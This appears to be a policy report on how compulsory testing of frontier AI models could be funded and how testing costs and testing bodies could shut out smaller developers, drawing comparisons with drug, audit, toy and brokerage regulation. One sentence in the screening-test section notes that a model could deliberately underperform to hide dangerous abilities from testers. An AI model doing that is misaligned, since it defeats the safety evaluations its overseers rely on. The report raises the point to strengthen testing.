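Tiers are simpler to run than a sliding scale, because the body only has to put each developer in a group. The FDA groups makers of generic drugs by how many approved generic drugs they have. In fiscal year 2027 it charges a large firm a yearly fee of $1,927,291, a medium one $770,916 and a small one $192,729, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. For medical devices, small businesses pay a quarter of the full application fee.

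Fee tiers for AI developers would need to be much further apart than those for generic drug companies, where a small firm pays a tenth as much as a large one. With the same ratios in the invented case, a small developer would owe $2.7 million, or 11% of its revenue. The large developers would pay only ten times that fee, although they have 1,200 times the revenue.

Tiers also make fees jump at each threshold. A single good contract could move a developer from the small tier to the medium one and raise its bill by $8 million. Charging the higher rate only on revenue above the threshold, as FINRA does, avoids this.

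Waivers help the smallest payers more directly. The FDA can waive the fee for a company's first drug application if the company has fewer than 500 employees. Affiliates' employees count towards that limit, so a large company cannot avoid the fee by applying through a small subsidiary. The agency can also waive a fee that would be a significant barrier to innovation because the applicant has limited resources. This second waiver is more flexible, but an official must judge who deserves it, and if AI testing fees had a similar waiver, an applicant's rivals could reasonably suspect favouritism.

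If the testing body waived fees for the four small developers, it would have to recover $150 million from the other 26 tests, and the price of each would rise from $5 million to $5.8 million. The larger developers would hardly notice the increase. But if the waiver covered only the first test, a small developer would owe 23% of its revenue when it submitted a second model.

Governments can also use fee waivers and discounts to favour domestic business. An FDA document on the proposed fees for 2028 to 2032 describes limiting the small-business waiver to companies based in the United States and halving application fees for companies that begin their human trials there. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that Congress would have to pass these changes. A similar rule for AI would favour American start-ups over foreign ones whose models carried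 the same risks, and might give foreign start-ups a reason to avoid the test.

| Formula in the invented case | Large developer pays | Medium developer pays | Small developer pays | Four large developers' share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fee | $13.6 million (0.05% of revenue) | $13.6 million (1.4%) | $13.6 million (55%) | 36% |
| Fee per test | $25 million (0.08%) | $10 million (1%) | $5 million (20%) | 67% |
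| Tiers with generic-drug ratios | $26.8 million (0.09%) | $10.7 million (1.1%) | $2.7 million (11%) | 71% |
| Fee per test, small developers exempt | $28.8 million (0.10%) | $11.5 million (1.2%) | Nothing | 77% |
| 20% from tests, 80% from revenue | $34.2 million (0.11%) | $3.0 million (0.30%) | $1.0 million (4%) | 91% |
| Revenue levy | $36.6 million (0.12%) | $1.2 million (0.12%) | $30,000 (0.12%) | 97% |

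### The price of sparing small developers

Under the revenue levy, the four large developers supply about 97% of the budget, compared with 67% under fees per test. The formula that charges small developers the least therefore makes the body most dependent on the largest. The PCAOB's levy was also concentrated in its early years, when the top 1,000 companies paid 87% of it and nearly two-thirds of companies paid $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. But no single company among a thousand can do much damage by objecting, whereas each large developer in the invented case supplies almost a quarter of the budget.

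If membership is voluntary, a large developer can credibly threaten to leave. Suppose one of the four resigns after a bad result and the body keeps its $150 million budget. The bill for each of the other three rises from $36.6 million to $48.3 million. They can afford it, but they now have a reason to ask the tester to be more accommodating so that nobody else leaves, and the tester's managers can understand this even if nobody mentions money.

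A compulsory levy removes the threat of resignation. The PCAOB is unusually effective at collecting its levy because an auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts while the company has overdue fees. A company can challenge how its share was calculated, and its auditor can keep working while the challenge is pending. For AI, federal agencies could refuse to buy from a developer that had not paid. Refusing to test its models instead would leave the public less protected.

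Compulsory fees shift some of the power over the tester to whoever approves its budget. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and its levy, and the levy may not exceed the expenses it is meant to cover. For 2026 the budget fell by 9.4% and the levy by 18.4%, and Ho reports that board members' pay fell too. General limits on federal spending also apply to the PCAOB, although its money comes from companies. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) states that $20.6 million would be held back in 2026 under these limits, while $22.8 million held back the year before became available again. A government that disliked an AI tester's findings could use the same approval power to shrink the tester.

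Fixing the budget for several years makes such pressure harder to apply after a particular result. Congress set the base revenue from drug fees for the five years from 2023 to 2027, and FINRA has published its rates up to 2029. But the FDA and the drug industry negotiate a new agreement for each period, including the agency's targets for faster reviews, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* (2026). The agency's authority to charge the fees expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it, so the agency has a strong reason to reach a deal with the companies. A levy for AI testing would be safer if the old rates continued automatically until a new agreement took effect.

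Reserves give the tester time to resist pressure from a developer that funds it. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) sets a reserve target of at least one year's spending. In the invented case, a reserve of $150 million could replace one large developer's contribution for about four years. FINRA started its reserves with money from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, but a new AI body would have to charge its members more, for example by adding 20% to every bill for five years.

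Reserves can grow too large, and members will then want their money back. In March 2026, FINRA returned $100 million of its 2025 fees. It first refunded the $1,200 minimum to every qualifying firm, then divided the rest in proportion to the other regulatory fees each had paid (FINRA, *Member Firm Fee Rebate*, 2026). FINRA also excludes fines from its budget forecasts and from decisions about staff pay. An AI tester with the power to fine should do the same, so that its budget and staff pay don't depend on finding violations.

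Capping each payer's share of the budget directly reduces dependence on any one payer, but it is expensive for the public. With a 15% cap in the hypothetical case, each large developer would pay $22.5 million a year. If the other payers' fees stayed the same, the public would have to pay about $56 million a year. With a 10% cap, the public would pay $86 million, more than half the budget.

The cap would also do little if the large developers acted together. At 15% each, the four would still supply 60% of the money, and three of the real labs are already planning SAFA together. Public money should probably cover at least the core staff and the most important tests, so the body could keep working if all the large developers stopped paying at once.

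Congress would also need to protect public funding, because lawmakers may be tempted to cut it as fees grow. By law, drug fees add to the money Congress gives the FDA for reviewing medicines and cannot replace it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process*, 2026). Even so, fees have paid for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs in recent years.

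### What happened when drug companies began to pay

Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, and the FDA used them to hire more reviewers. At the time, the agency took an average of more than 29 months to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports the fees. The Chamber says the median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the change if a few very slow reviews raised the old average. But reviews did get faster, as Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office, found in 2002. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001.

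It is disputed whether the drugs became less safe. The audit office found that companies withdrew, for safety reasons, 3.10% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. So few drugs are withdrawn that the difference may be due to chance, and the office warned that the difference depended on the years chosen.

In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that approvals bunched up just before the review deadlines that came with the fee law. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, or to need a severe warning, than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that the difference was not significant in their own figures. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar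 pattern in a 2012 study.

In another 2008 study, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues compared the harm with the benefit of getting drugs sooner. They estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on an extreme assumption, they put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at about 56,000 years. These estimates depend heavily on how much good the new drugs did, and they leave out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

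There is much better evidence that money can speed up a safety review than that fees corrupt it. The evidence doesn't settle whether dependence on fees made the FDA lenient. Carpenter compared drugs that the same fee-funded agency had reviewed, so his results point to the deadlines rather than the source of the money. Comparisons of the years before and after 1992 don't isolate the effect of the fees, because the fees, the deadlines and the extra staff all arrived together.

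Both dangers could be greater for an AI tester. A drug company that wants to sell in the United States cannot apply to a more lenient agency instead, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary body like SAFA. The 30-day limit in Hassabis's plan is also much shorter than any deadline for reviewing a drug. If developers negotiate speed targets in return for their fees, the agreement should also include a quality target, such as a limit on the number of serious weaknesses discovered after release that the test should have found.

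For the first ten years that the FDA collected drug fees, it could spend them on reviewing new drugs but not on watching for harm from drugs already in use. An AI scheme that charged only for tests before release would repeat this flaw, leaving no dedicated money for retesting a model after its developer changed it. A yearly charge on each model still on sale, like the FDA's charge on approved drugs, could fund that work.

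## Checking whether costs exclude smaller developers, and relieving them

A revenue levy can cut a small developer's bill to $30,000 a year, as in the invented case above. Testing may still keep it out of the market, because the developer also has to pay staff to prepare the model and then wait for the result. Compulsory testing of AI is too new to show how many developers give up for these reasons. There is evidence from older industries on how compulsory checks affect small firms, but it applies to AI only by analogy.

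### How a fixed cost keeps companies out

A developer will build a model only if it expects to earn back what it spends. Suppose it keeps a share *m* of its revenue after paying to run the model for customers. If development costs D and testing costs T, the model has to bring in at least

R = (D + T) ÷ m

If *m* is one half and development costs $5 million, the developer needs $10 million in revenue without a test. The most expensive test in the earlier budget, at $2.68 million including the developer's own staff, raises that to $15.4 million. For a model that costs $500 million to develop, the same test raises the required revenue from $1 billion to $1.005 billion.

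Testing is a heavier burden when developers don't know which models will sell. If only one small model in five finds customers, its revenue has to cover the cost of all five. That requires $50 million in revenue without tests and $77 million with them.

A company with a model already on sale has spent its development money, so it will pay for a test whenever the model's future profit exceeds the test's cost, T. A new testing rule therefore removes existing models that earn very little. It also prevents new models that would have made a modest profit, which a count of company closures will miss.

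### Small companies and the controls audit

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 followed accounting scandals at Enron and other large American companies. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(b) adds a check by an outside auditor. Companies whose publicly held shares are worth less than $75 million have always been exempt from this audit, so economists can compare similar companies above and below that threshold.

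Iliev did this in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) for 2004, when companies above the line first had to comply. Some had already shrunk the value of their publicly held shares to stay below it, which could have distorted the comparison, so he used each company's value in 2002, before the line existed, to predict which side it would be on. He found that compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously but, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms. His sample had only 301 companies and covers the first year, when costs were probably highest.

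Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation*, treated the shrinking as evidence. He collected about 161,000 yearly figures from company filings between 1993 and 2015 and counted how many fell into each $1 million band near the line. He then estimated how many there would have been without the rule by drawing a smooth curve through the bands further away. Before 2003, the two counts matched. Afterwards, the bands from $66 million to $75 million held 257 (19%) more observations than the 1,334 he expected. Many companies stayed at around $70 million, which left room for an unexpected rise in their share price.

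Dharmapala used the size of this cluster to estimate that the audit would cost a company near the line a net $4 million to $6 million over the years the company expected to avoid it. That is 5% to 8% of $75 million. The estimate depends on several added assumptions, but Dharmapala notes that it is broadly similar to earlier estimates made by other methods.

Regulators expected the cost to fall as companies and auditors gained experience. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jenny McCallen and three colleagues describe how they tested this on companies worth $25 million to $125 million. From 2004 to 2015, companies that had the audit paid 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones, and their overheads were 25% higher. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010 but widened again when regulators began to examine auditors' work more closely. McCallen and her colleagues found no sign that the audited companies' accounts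 were more reliable. The cost of AI testing could also fall with experience, then rise again whenever a supervisor demands more thorough work.

More recent figures are lower. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. Many of these companies were probably much larger than those near the $75 million line, because young companies can keep an exemption until their revenue passes $1.235 billion. A small biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. The chief executive of Arcutis, which makes treatments for skin diseases, testified that the company had so far spent $11 million on the audit requirement, according to Thomson Reuters.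 Both companies had an interest in reporting high costs.

There is less evidence that the costs drove companies out of the stock market. Dharmapala cites research finding that after the act, small American companies became more likely to leave the market by selling to private buyers, compared with similar companies abroad. GAO cites a 2014 study in which some small private companies sold themselves to a listed company instead of listing their own shares. A small AI lab that could not afford testing might also sell itself to a large one rather than close, and a count of closures would not include it.

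### Toys, dolls and cribs

In 2008 Congress required makers of children's products to have them tested by an approved outside laboratory. A laboratory charges about the same whether the maker sells a hundred toys or a million. The best source on the effects is *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations*, written in 2021 by staff of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the law.

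One maker of wooden toys, with about 1,000 products, had expected to pay $1 million for each round of tests but cut this to about $50,000 by testing parts that many of its toys shared. Testing costs, not safety concerns, still led it to drop many products that sold in small numbers. An importer gave up on a handmade German doll that would have cost $2,350 to test. Several suppliers reported that small makers of custom cribs had left the market.

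These are individual accounts, mostly from people with a complaint, so they show that testing ended some products but not how many. They also suggest that small firms drop products before they close. An AI developer might likewise stay in business but stop releasing specialised models or publishing model weights.

In 2011 Congress gave the smallest makers some relief. To qualify in 2026, a business must have had no more than $1,480,296 in revenue in 2025 and make fewer than 7,500 units of the product, according to CPSC. CPSC's *Small Batch* explains that, for some safety rules, a qualifying business can test the product itself, use another laboratory or rely on a supplier's written assurance. The "Group A" rules always require an approved laboratory, according to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturers and Third Party*. These include the rules on pacifiers and on small parts in products for children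 under three.

About 2,300 businesses registered for the relief in 2019. Many others are small by the government's usual definition but earn too much to qualify.

### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to protect personal data and obtain consent for many uses of it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

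The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, which counts against the argument that a rule like this removes only apps nobody wanted. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a cost that discourages half of them also prevents many good ones. Average use of each new app rose, as one would expect if developers now started only the projects they thought would attract more users.

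Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparable group of unaffected apps, because the law covered any developer with European users. Another change in the app market in 2018 could therefore explain part of the fall. The law also reduced advertising income, so fixed costs were not the only cause. And some apps may have disappeared because they could not operate without misusing personal data, which the law was meant to stop.

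Apps are cheap to make, so an effect this large is unlikely among companies that train frontier models. The thousands of firms that modify existing AI models are more like app developers.

### Why there are fewer brokerage firms

The number of firms belonging to FINRA, Hassabis's model for an AI tester, fell 29%, from 4,455 in 2011 to 3,184 in 2025, according to its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026). Most of the recent decline was among small firms, those with 150 or fewer registered representatives, whose number fell from 3,048 in 2021 to 2,832 in 2025. The number of mid-size firms rose from 185 to 197 over the same period.

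In *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, FINRA's chief economist, Sokobin (2026), names regulatory costs as a likely cause of the decline, along with competition, the advantages of size in buying technology, and succession planning. The decline therefore isn't proof that industry-funded regulation drives out small firms. FINRA's fees are too low to explain much of it, since a firm with $1 million in revenue pays an assessment of $1,200 a year. The cost of compliance staff may matter more.

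Some small firms may have switched to giving only investment advice, which the SEC or the states supervise. The number of advice-only firms rose from 29,080 in 2016 to 32,263 in 2025. Firms could have switched to escape FINRA or because customers wanted advice more than trading, and FINRA's counts do not separate the two. The number of firms leaving FINRA fell from 294 in 2011 to 163 in 2025, but the number joining also fell, from 172 to 98. All 98 firms that joined in 2025 were small, so the costs had not shut small firms out of the industry.

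Of the four cases, the controls audit gives the best evidence that a fixed compliance cost changes what small firms do, because it has a comparison group. The app study suggests the largest effect but has no comparison group. The brokerage figures alone are not enough to support a conclusion either way.

### Which AI developers are close to the line

The labs just behind the leaders can usually afford a test. Mistral, a French developer, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, enough to pay for the most expensive test in the budget several hundred times. Such companies have more to fear from delay and unclear rules than from the cost of testing. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined the heads of dozens of European companies in asking the EU to pause parts of its AI Act for two years. They objected to the rules' overall complexity and did not single out testing.

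Developers who give away their open-weight models are in a weaker position because they may have no sales from which to recover the cost of testing. In July 2026, 235 companies signed an open letter supporting open-weight models, arguing that relying on a few closed models weakens competition (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). That is a reason to avoid excluding open-weight developers, but the passages Willison quotes include no estimate of what a test would cost them. Microsoft led the effort, and Nvidia and Amazon signed. All three sell chips or computing to open-weight developers and could afford any test themselves.

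Universities can come close to some coverage thresholds. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus. That is nearly two-thirds of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, though only a sixteenth of the American figure of 10²⁶. The project ran on a public supercomputer, but a university that gets computing time this way would still need separate money to pay the biologists who help with testing.

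Firms that modify other companies' models are by far the largest group. Many of them could need a test if the threshold were based on benchmark scores.

The Decoder expects mandatory review by an American agency to favour large, well-funded companies, and thinks it could shut Chinese open-weight models out of the US market. The prediction is plausible, but The Decoder gives no figures to support it. Smaller American labs made a more specific complaint in 2026, which was about the unpublished voluntary framework rather than the price of a test.

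### The EU code's terms for small firms

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk, in addition to its own tests.

The developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as another model that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and did not find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

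The code offers small firms help but no general exemption from outside testing. They may ask the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, for support or resources. The code also allows for simpler compliance, such as lighter reporting duties. These terms also apply to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets.

How much this helps depends on what the AI Office provides, since a firm may ask for resources but has no right to them. The exception for similar models probably helps established labs most, because a developer has to know the comparison model in detail. That is easy if the model is its own previous release, but a newcomer doesn't have one. The other exception will help a start-up that no evaluator has time for, but its model will be released without any outside testing.

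### Whether anyone who can train a frontier model can afford a test

Supporters of compulsory testing have a strong reply. Even the most expensive test in the budget would add only about 2% to the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the developer knows before training that it will need the test, so it can raise the money in advance. This argument holds for almost every developer that would be covered by the American schemes that set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

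This argument is weaker for models that cost less to train. Suppose a developer can easily afford a test that costs less than 5% of its training run. The most expensive test is then easy to afford only if the training run cost at least $54 million, and the cheapest only if it cost at least $7 million. A developer that reaches the frontier by distillation, or by improving someone else's open-weight model, might spend far less than either amount.

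The argument will also weaken over time. If the cost of training a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that costs $500 million to train today will cost less than $54 million in about two years. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it will reach that level in about one year. A fixed capability threshold would then cover developers for whom the test was a serious expense, unless testing also became cheaper.

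### Ways to reduce the burden

The table shows what a small developer would still pay under each form of relief if its model needed the most expensive test. That test costs $2.04 million for the tester's work and $640,000 for the developer's own staff. The figures leave out the cost of waiting.

| Relief | What the developer still pays | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.68 million | |
| Exemption | Nothing | Developers just below the exemption line |
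| Fee waiver | $640,000 | Start-ups and universities short of cash |
| Screening test first | $586,000 on average, if the screen costs $50,000 and one model in five goes on to the full test | Developers of ordinary models |
| Reuse of a base model's results | $670,000, if a quarter of the work remains | Firms that modify open-weight models |
| Free shared test suites | $2.37 million, if they replace the new human comparison group and the share of a laboratory trial | Developers that test their own models early |
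| Free test at a public laboratory | $640,000 | Developers without secure facilities or contacts among testers |
| Longer deadline | $2.68 million, but later | Companies that have just crossed the line |

**Exemption** saves a developer the most money but gives up the most safety. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that companies exempt from the controls audit saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. The sample covered 5,302 companies (freewritings.law, 2018), so each saved about $73,000 on average. But some failed to find and fix weak controls, which Ge and colleagues estimate reduced their operating performance by $719 million. Investors also learned late of problems that eventually cut the companies' market value by $935 million. These results conflict with McCallen's finding that the audit did not make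 accounts more reliable, and economists have not settled the question.

The exemption may be riskiest for the newest companies. According to SEC figures in GAO's report, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies had to correct serious errors in their accounts each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of audited companies in the next size band. The rate was 4% for recently listed companies, which have their own exemption. Exempting new AI developers would likewise spare those with the least experience of handling dangerous models.

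In financial regulation, an exemption can cover most companies and still leave most of the money protected. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), proposed in May, would exempt 81% of public companies from the audit of internal controls, but the other 19% account for 93.5% of the value of publicly held shares. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, objects that about 60% of the companies now audited would become exempt. Its members would lose work, but AI regulators should still take the objection seriously, because the harm a model can do is not proportional to how much its developer is worth.

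An exemption for AI developers would therefore be safer if it applied to particular risks, as the one for toys does. A small developer could do its own tests for less serious dangers but would always need an outside test for biological weapons. Under the SEC proposal, a company would also have to exceed the threshold two years in a row before the heavier duties applied. For AI, that rule would suit a threshold based on revenue, since a single good contract would not trigger an audit, but it would be dangerous for a threshold based on capability.

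**A fee waiver** need not reduce safety, because the model goes through the same test and someone else pays. The developer still has to pay its own staff and wait for the test, so a waiver may not be enough for a university group with no spare engineers. A tester might also put waived tests at the back of the queue. The rules should give waived tests the same deadlines as paid ones, and the tester should publish its waiting times for both.

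**A screening test** reduces the average cost if

S < (1 − q) × T

where S is the cost of the screen, T the cost of the full test and q the share of models that go on to the full test. With a $50,000 screen and a $2.68 million test, the screen pays for itself even if it clears only one model in fifty. That leaves room for caution. The tester could set the pass mark low enough to send two models in five to the full test, and the average cost would still be only $1.1 million.

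The risk of a short screening test is that a dangerous model passes it. CPSC allows laboratories to screen some materials for lead with X-rays, which is quicker and cheaper than chemical analysis. Unlike lead under an X-ray, a model's dangerous abilities can go undetected in a short test because the testers did not draw them out or because the model deliberately underperformed. Testers should regularly give the full test to a few models that passed the screen, to estimate how many dangerous ones it misses.

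**Reusing a base model's test results** is the closest parallel to testing toy parts. If one full test of a popular open-weight model cost $2.68 million and 50 firms built products on that model, each firm's share would be about $54,000. Someone has to pay for the test first, and the model's developer may be a foreign company with no reason to do so. Funding the test would be a good use of public money.

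The toy rules also limit the reuse of test results. A crib maker can add a custom decoration without retesting the whole crib, but a new structure requires a new test. Similarly, extra training on customer service dialogues probably shouldn't require a full retest of a model, but extra training in biology should. The line is harder to draw for models, though, because training on one task can weaken safeguards against misuse in another. A modified model should at least go through the screening test again.

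Customers can also undo this relief. The wooden toy maker struggled to get an online retailer to accept its results for shared parts, and CPSC has no power to make retailers accept them. If cloud companies or banks insisted on a full test of every modified model, the small developer would save nothing. The testing body could reduce this problem by issuing the same certificate whichever route a model took.

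**Free shared test suites** are useful mainly before the official test. The UK AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A small developer that can run good tests during training will find problems while they are still cheap to fix. Free suites save little on the official test, because most of its cost is labor. The tester should release practice versions and keep the official test questions secret.

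**A public laboratory** could test small developers' models for free. This would not reduce safety if the tests are the same, and the laboratory would have no paying client to please. The problem is money and staff. Running ten of the most expensive tests a year would cost the laboratory $20 million, more than CAISI's budget of about $15 million in fiscal 2026. Ten of the cheapest would cost less than $3 million. If the laboratory is short of staff, small developers will wait longer than rich ones that can pay a private tester.

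**Longer deadlines** are harmless for paperwork. The SEC proposal would give the smallest companies 30 more days to file their annual reports, and a small AI developer could have a few extra months to write its safety plan or prepare for its first audit. But a longer test does not help a start-up that is spending $1.5 million a month while it waits. And if the extra time lets a company release a model before testing, the public bears the risk in the meantime, which is unacceptable for an open-weight model.

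Grace periods also tend to last. In 2003 the SEC temporarily delayed Section 404 for companies below $75 million. It repeatedly extended the delay for the outside audit until Congress made that exemption permanent in 2010. A law on AI testing should end any grace period on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it.

The best combination is probably the short screening test proposed earlier, reuse of base results where the changes are minor, and a free full test for small developers whose models fail the screen. The public or the large developers would have to pay for it.

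### What a reviewer should measure

A reviewer checking whether testing excludes small developers needs figures from before the scheme began. Janßen and colleagues point out that a coming rule can discourage new products before it takes effect. Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, so the reviewer should start with data from early 2026 or before.

| Figure to collect | Pattern that suggests exclusion | Another possible cause |
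|---|---|---|
| Total cost of testing as a share of revenue and of spending, by size of developer | The share rises steeply for smaller developers | One-off costs of a first test |
| New developers reaching the coverage threshold each year | Fewer than before the scheme | Less investment, or dearer chips |
| Developers just below the threshold | An unusual cluster | Ordinary limits on budgets or hardware |
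| Models that developers cancelled, or released only abroad, after learning what a test would cost | Most come from small developers | Weak demand |
| Days from application to result, by size of developer | Small developers wait longer | Incomplete applications |
| Small developers that sold themselves to larger ones | A rise after testing began | Competition for staff |

The total cost has to include the developer's own staff and the delay as well as the fee. CPSC's staff consider a cost potentially significant if it exceeds 1% of annual revenue, in line with other federal agencies. By that standard, one expensive test a year is potentially significant for a developer with less than $268 million in revenue, and one cheap test a year is potentially significant for a developer with less than $36 million. Many AI start-ups have large investments and little revenue, so the reviewer should also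 compare the cost with yearly spending.

Statistical methods from other industries will rarely work here because an AI scheme might cover only a dozen developers. Dharmapala could detect a cluster of companies below the threshold because he had thousands of companies near it. The reviewer will have to contact each developer that asked about a test and then dropped out, and check its explanation against its budget. Interviews with developers that remain in the market will miss any that left because of the cost.

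A developer that withdraws a model because the test found a serious danger should be counted separately. Testing is meant to lead to such withdrawals, and counting them as exclusion would make a strict tester look unfair. Because both the tester and its large members would benefit from a low count of exclusions, an outside body such as GAO should collect the figures and publish them every year.

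## Recognising when the tester controls who may compete

A tester controls who may compete if it can refuse a pass for a bad reason and developers have no alternative. This is true even if the test is cheap and quick, and whatever the tester's founders intended.

Five conditions give a tester control over who may compete. Any one of them alone is usually tolerable, but they do harm in combination. Some are hard to avoid while so few people know how to test a frontier model.

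### What gives a tester power over entry

A tester has little power over a developer that can sell its model without a pass. A law can make the pass necessary, as in the last stage of Hassabis's plan, but so can buyers and insurers. In May 2026 ARI asked the administration to deny government contracts to large developers whose models failed a security review, according to Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026). A bank might want a certificate before it connects a model to customers' accounts, and an insurer might refuse to cover a model without one.

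Cloud companies matter most, because a developer with no data centre of its own has to rent from them. If the three largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all required a SAFA certificate, the requirement would be almost as binding on small developers as a law, and one of SAFA's founders would be helping to enforce it.

A safety test needs to have some effect on sales, since developers can otherwise ignore the tester. Certification is compulsory for airliners, but that alone does not let one manufacturer shut out another.

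When there is only one tester, developers cannot go elsewhere if it makes a mistake, and it has no commercial reason to be quick or polite. This is tolerable when the tester is accountable. Drug companies can apply only to the FDA, but their rivals do not run it, and it publishes its evidence requirements. SAFA's founders want it to certify independent auditors, so SAFA could end up deciding whether developers ever have an alternative to it.

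Companies can misuse a safety test by writing criteria that their competitors cannot meet. Suppose a criterion requires the developer to monitor every user and to be able to switch the model off. A lab that sells access through its own servers can comply easily, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot. The criterion may be sensible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but for a model of ordinary ability it would mainly protect the labs that wrote it. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model clears it.

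Rivals can also benefit from seeing the results. If a lab learned early in a competitor's 30-day test how strong the new model was, it could launch its own model sooner or cut its prices.

The labs' engineers know more about frontier models than almost anyone, so a testing body that barred them from drafting tests would write worse ones. Engineers can help with drafting as long as outsiders make the final decisions. But the body rarely needs to show one lab's results to another before release. If it finds a weakness that other labs' models may share, it can describe the weakness to them without revealing the tested model's score or launch date.

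A tester has to keep its held-out questions secret, but it has no such reason to hide which dangers it tests for, how it scores the answers, what counts as failing, or how long a decision takes. De Mooy uses much the same features (published thresholds, fixed time limits, clear outcomes and accountability) to distinguish a governance process from officials' discretion.

Vague criteria can be worse than secret ones, because even an inspector who sees everything cannot tell whether the tester applied them fairly. The FRONTIER Act's criterion, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, can be criticised as vague in this way. Two honest verifiers could reach opposite answers about the same model, so a dishonest verifier could defend either answer.

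Finally, a developer may have no way to appeal. An appeal limits the damage from the other faults because it forces the tester to give reasons to someone outside. It has to be fast, since a start-up with enough money for eight months cannot wait six months for a ruling. The people hearing it also need the power to order a new test. If they can only check whether the tester followed its own procedure, they cannot correct a badly designed test.

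| Combination | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Developers need a pass, but none of the other conditions holds | Tolerable, and useful for safety |
| Only one tester exists, but nobody needs its pass | Tolerable, since developers can ignore it |
| Rivals write the criteria, but nobody needs the pass | Mostly tolerable; many industry standards begin this way |
| Developers need a pass from the only tester | Tolerable with published criteria and a quick appeal |
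| Developers need a pass, and rivals control the criteria | Harmful even with several testers, because all of them apply the same criteria |
| Developers need a pass, the criteria are secret or vague, and there is no appeal | Harmful even without rivals, because officials can play favourites |
| All five conditions | The tester's founders decide who competes |

Under the plans reported by early December 2026, competitors would write SAFA's criteria, and no appeal process outside the body is known. But SAFA would not yet control entry, because no developer would need its certificate and other testers would exist. It could gain that control without changing its rules if large customers began to ask for the certificate. Its founders would find it easiest to hand over votes and set up an appeal panel now, before either step would lose them money.

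### The "cartel" charge

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Aidan Gomez accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel. Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that the risks are real and that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to letting a few dominant companies write those guardrails and decide how fast the technology advances.

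Gomez compares the plan with the SEC's treatment of credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC began to rely on "nationally recognised" agencies for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. It designated three and published no criteria for others to qualify. According to Gomez, the number was still three after 25 years, and those agencies went on to give top ratings to securities built from risky mortgages.

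The SEC did admit four more agencies in the meantime, but mergers brought the number back to three. It is also unclear whether more agencies would have produced better ratings. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch, the smallest of the three, took business from Moody's and S&P, the two larger agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. The comparison supports Gomez on publishing the criteria, but it is also a reason not to rely on competition alone.

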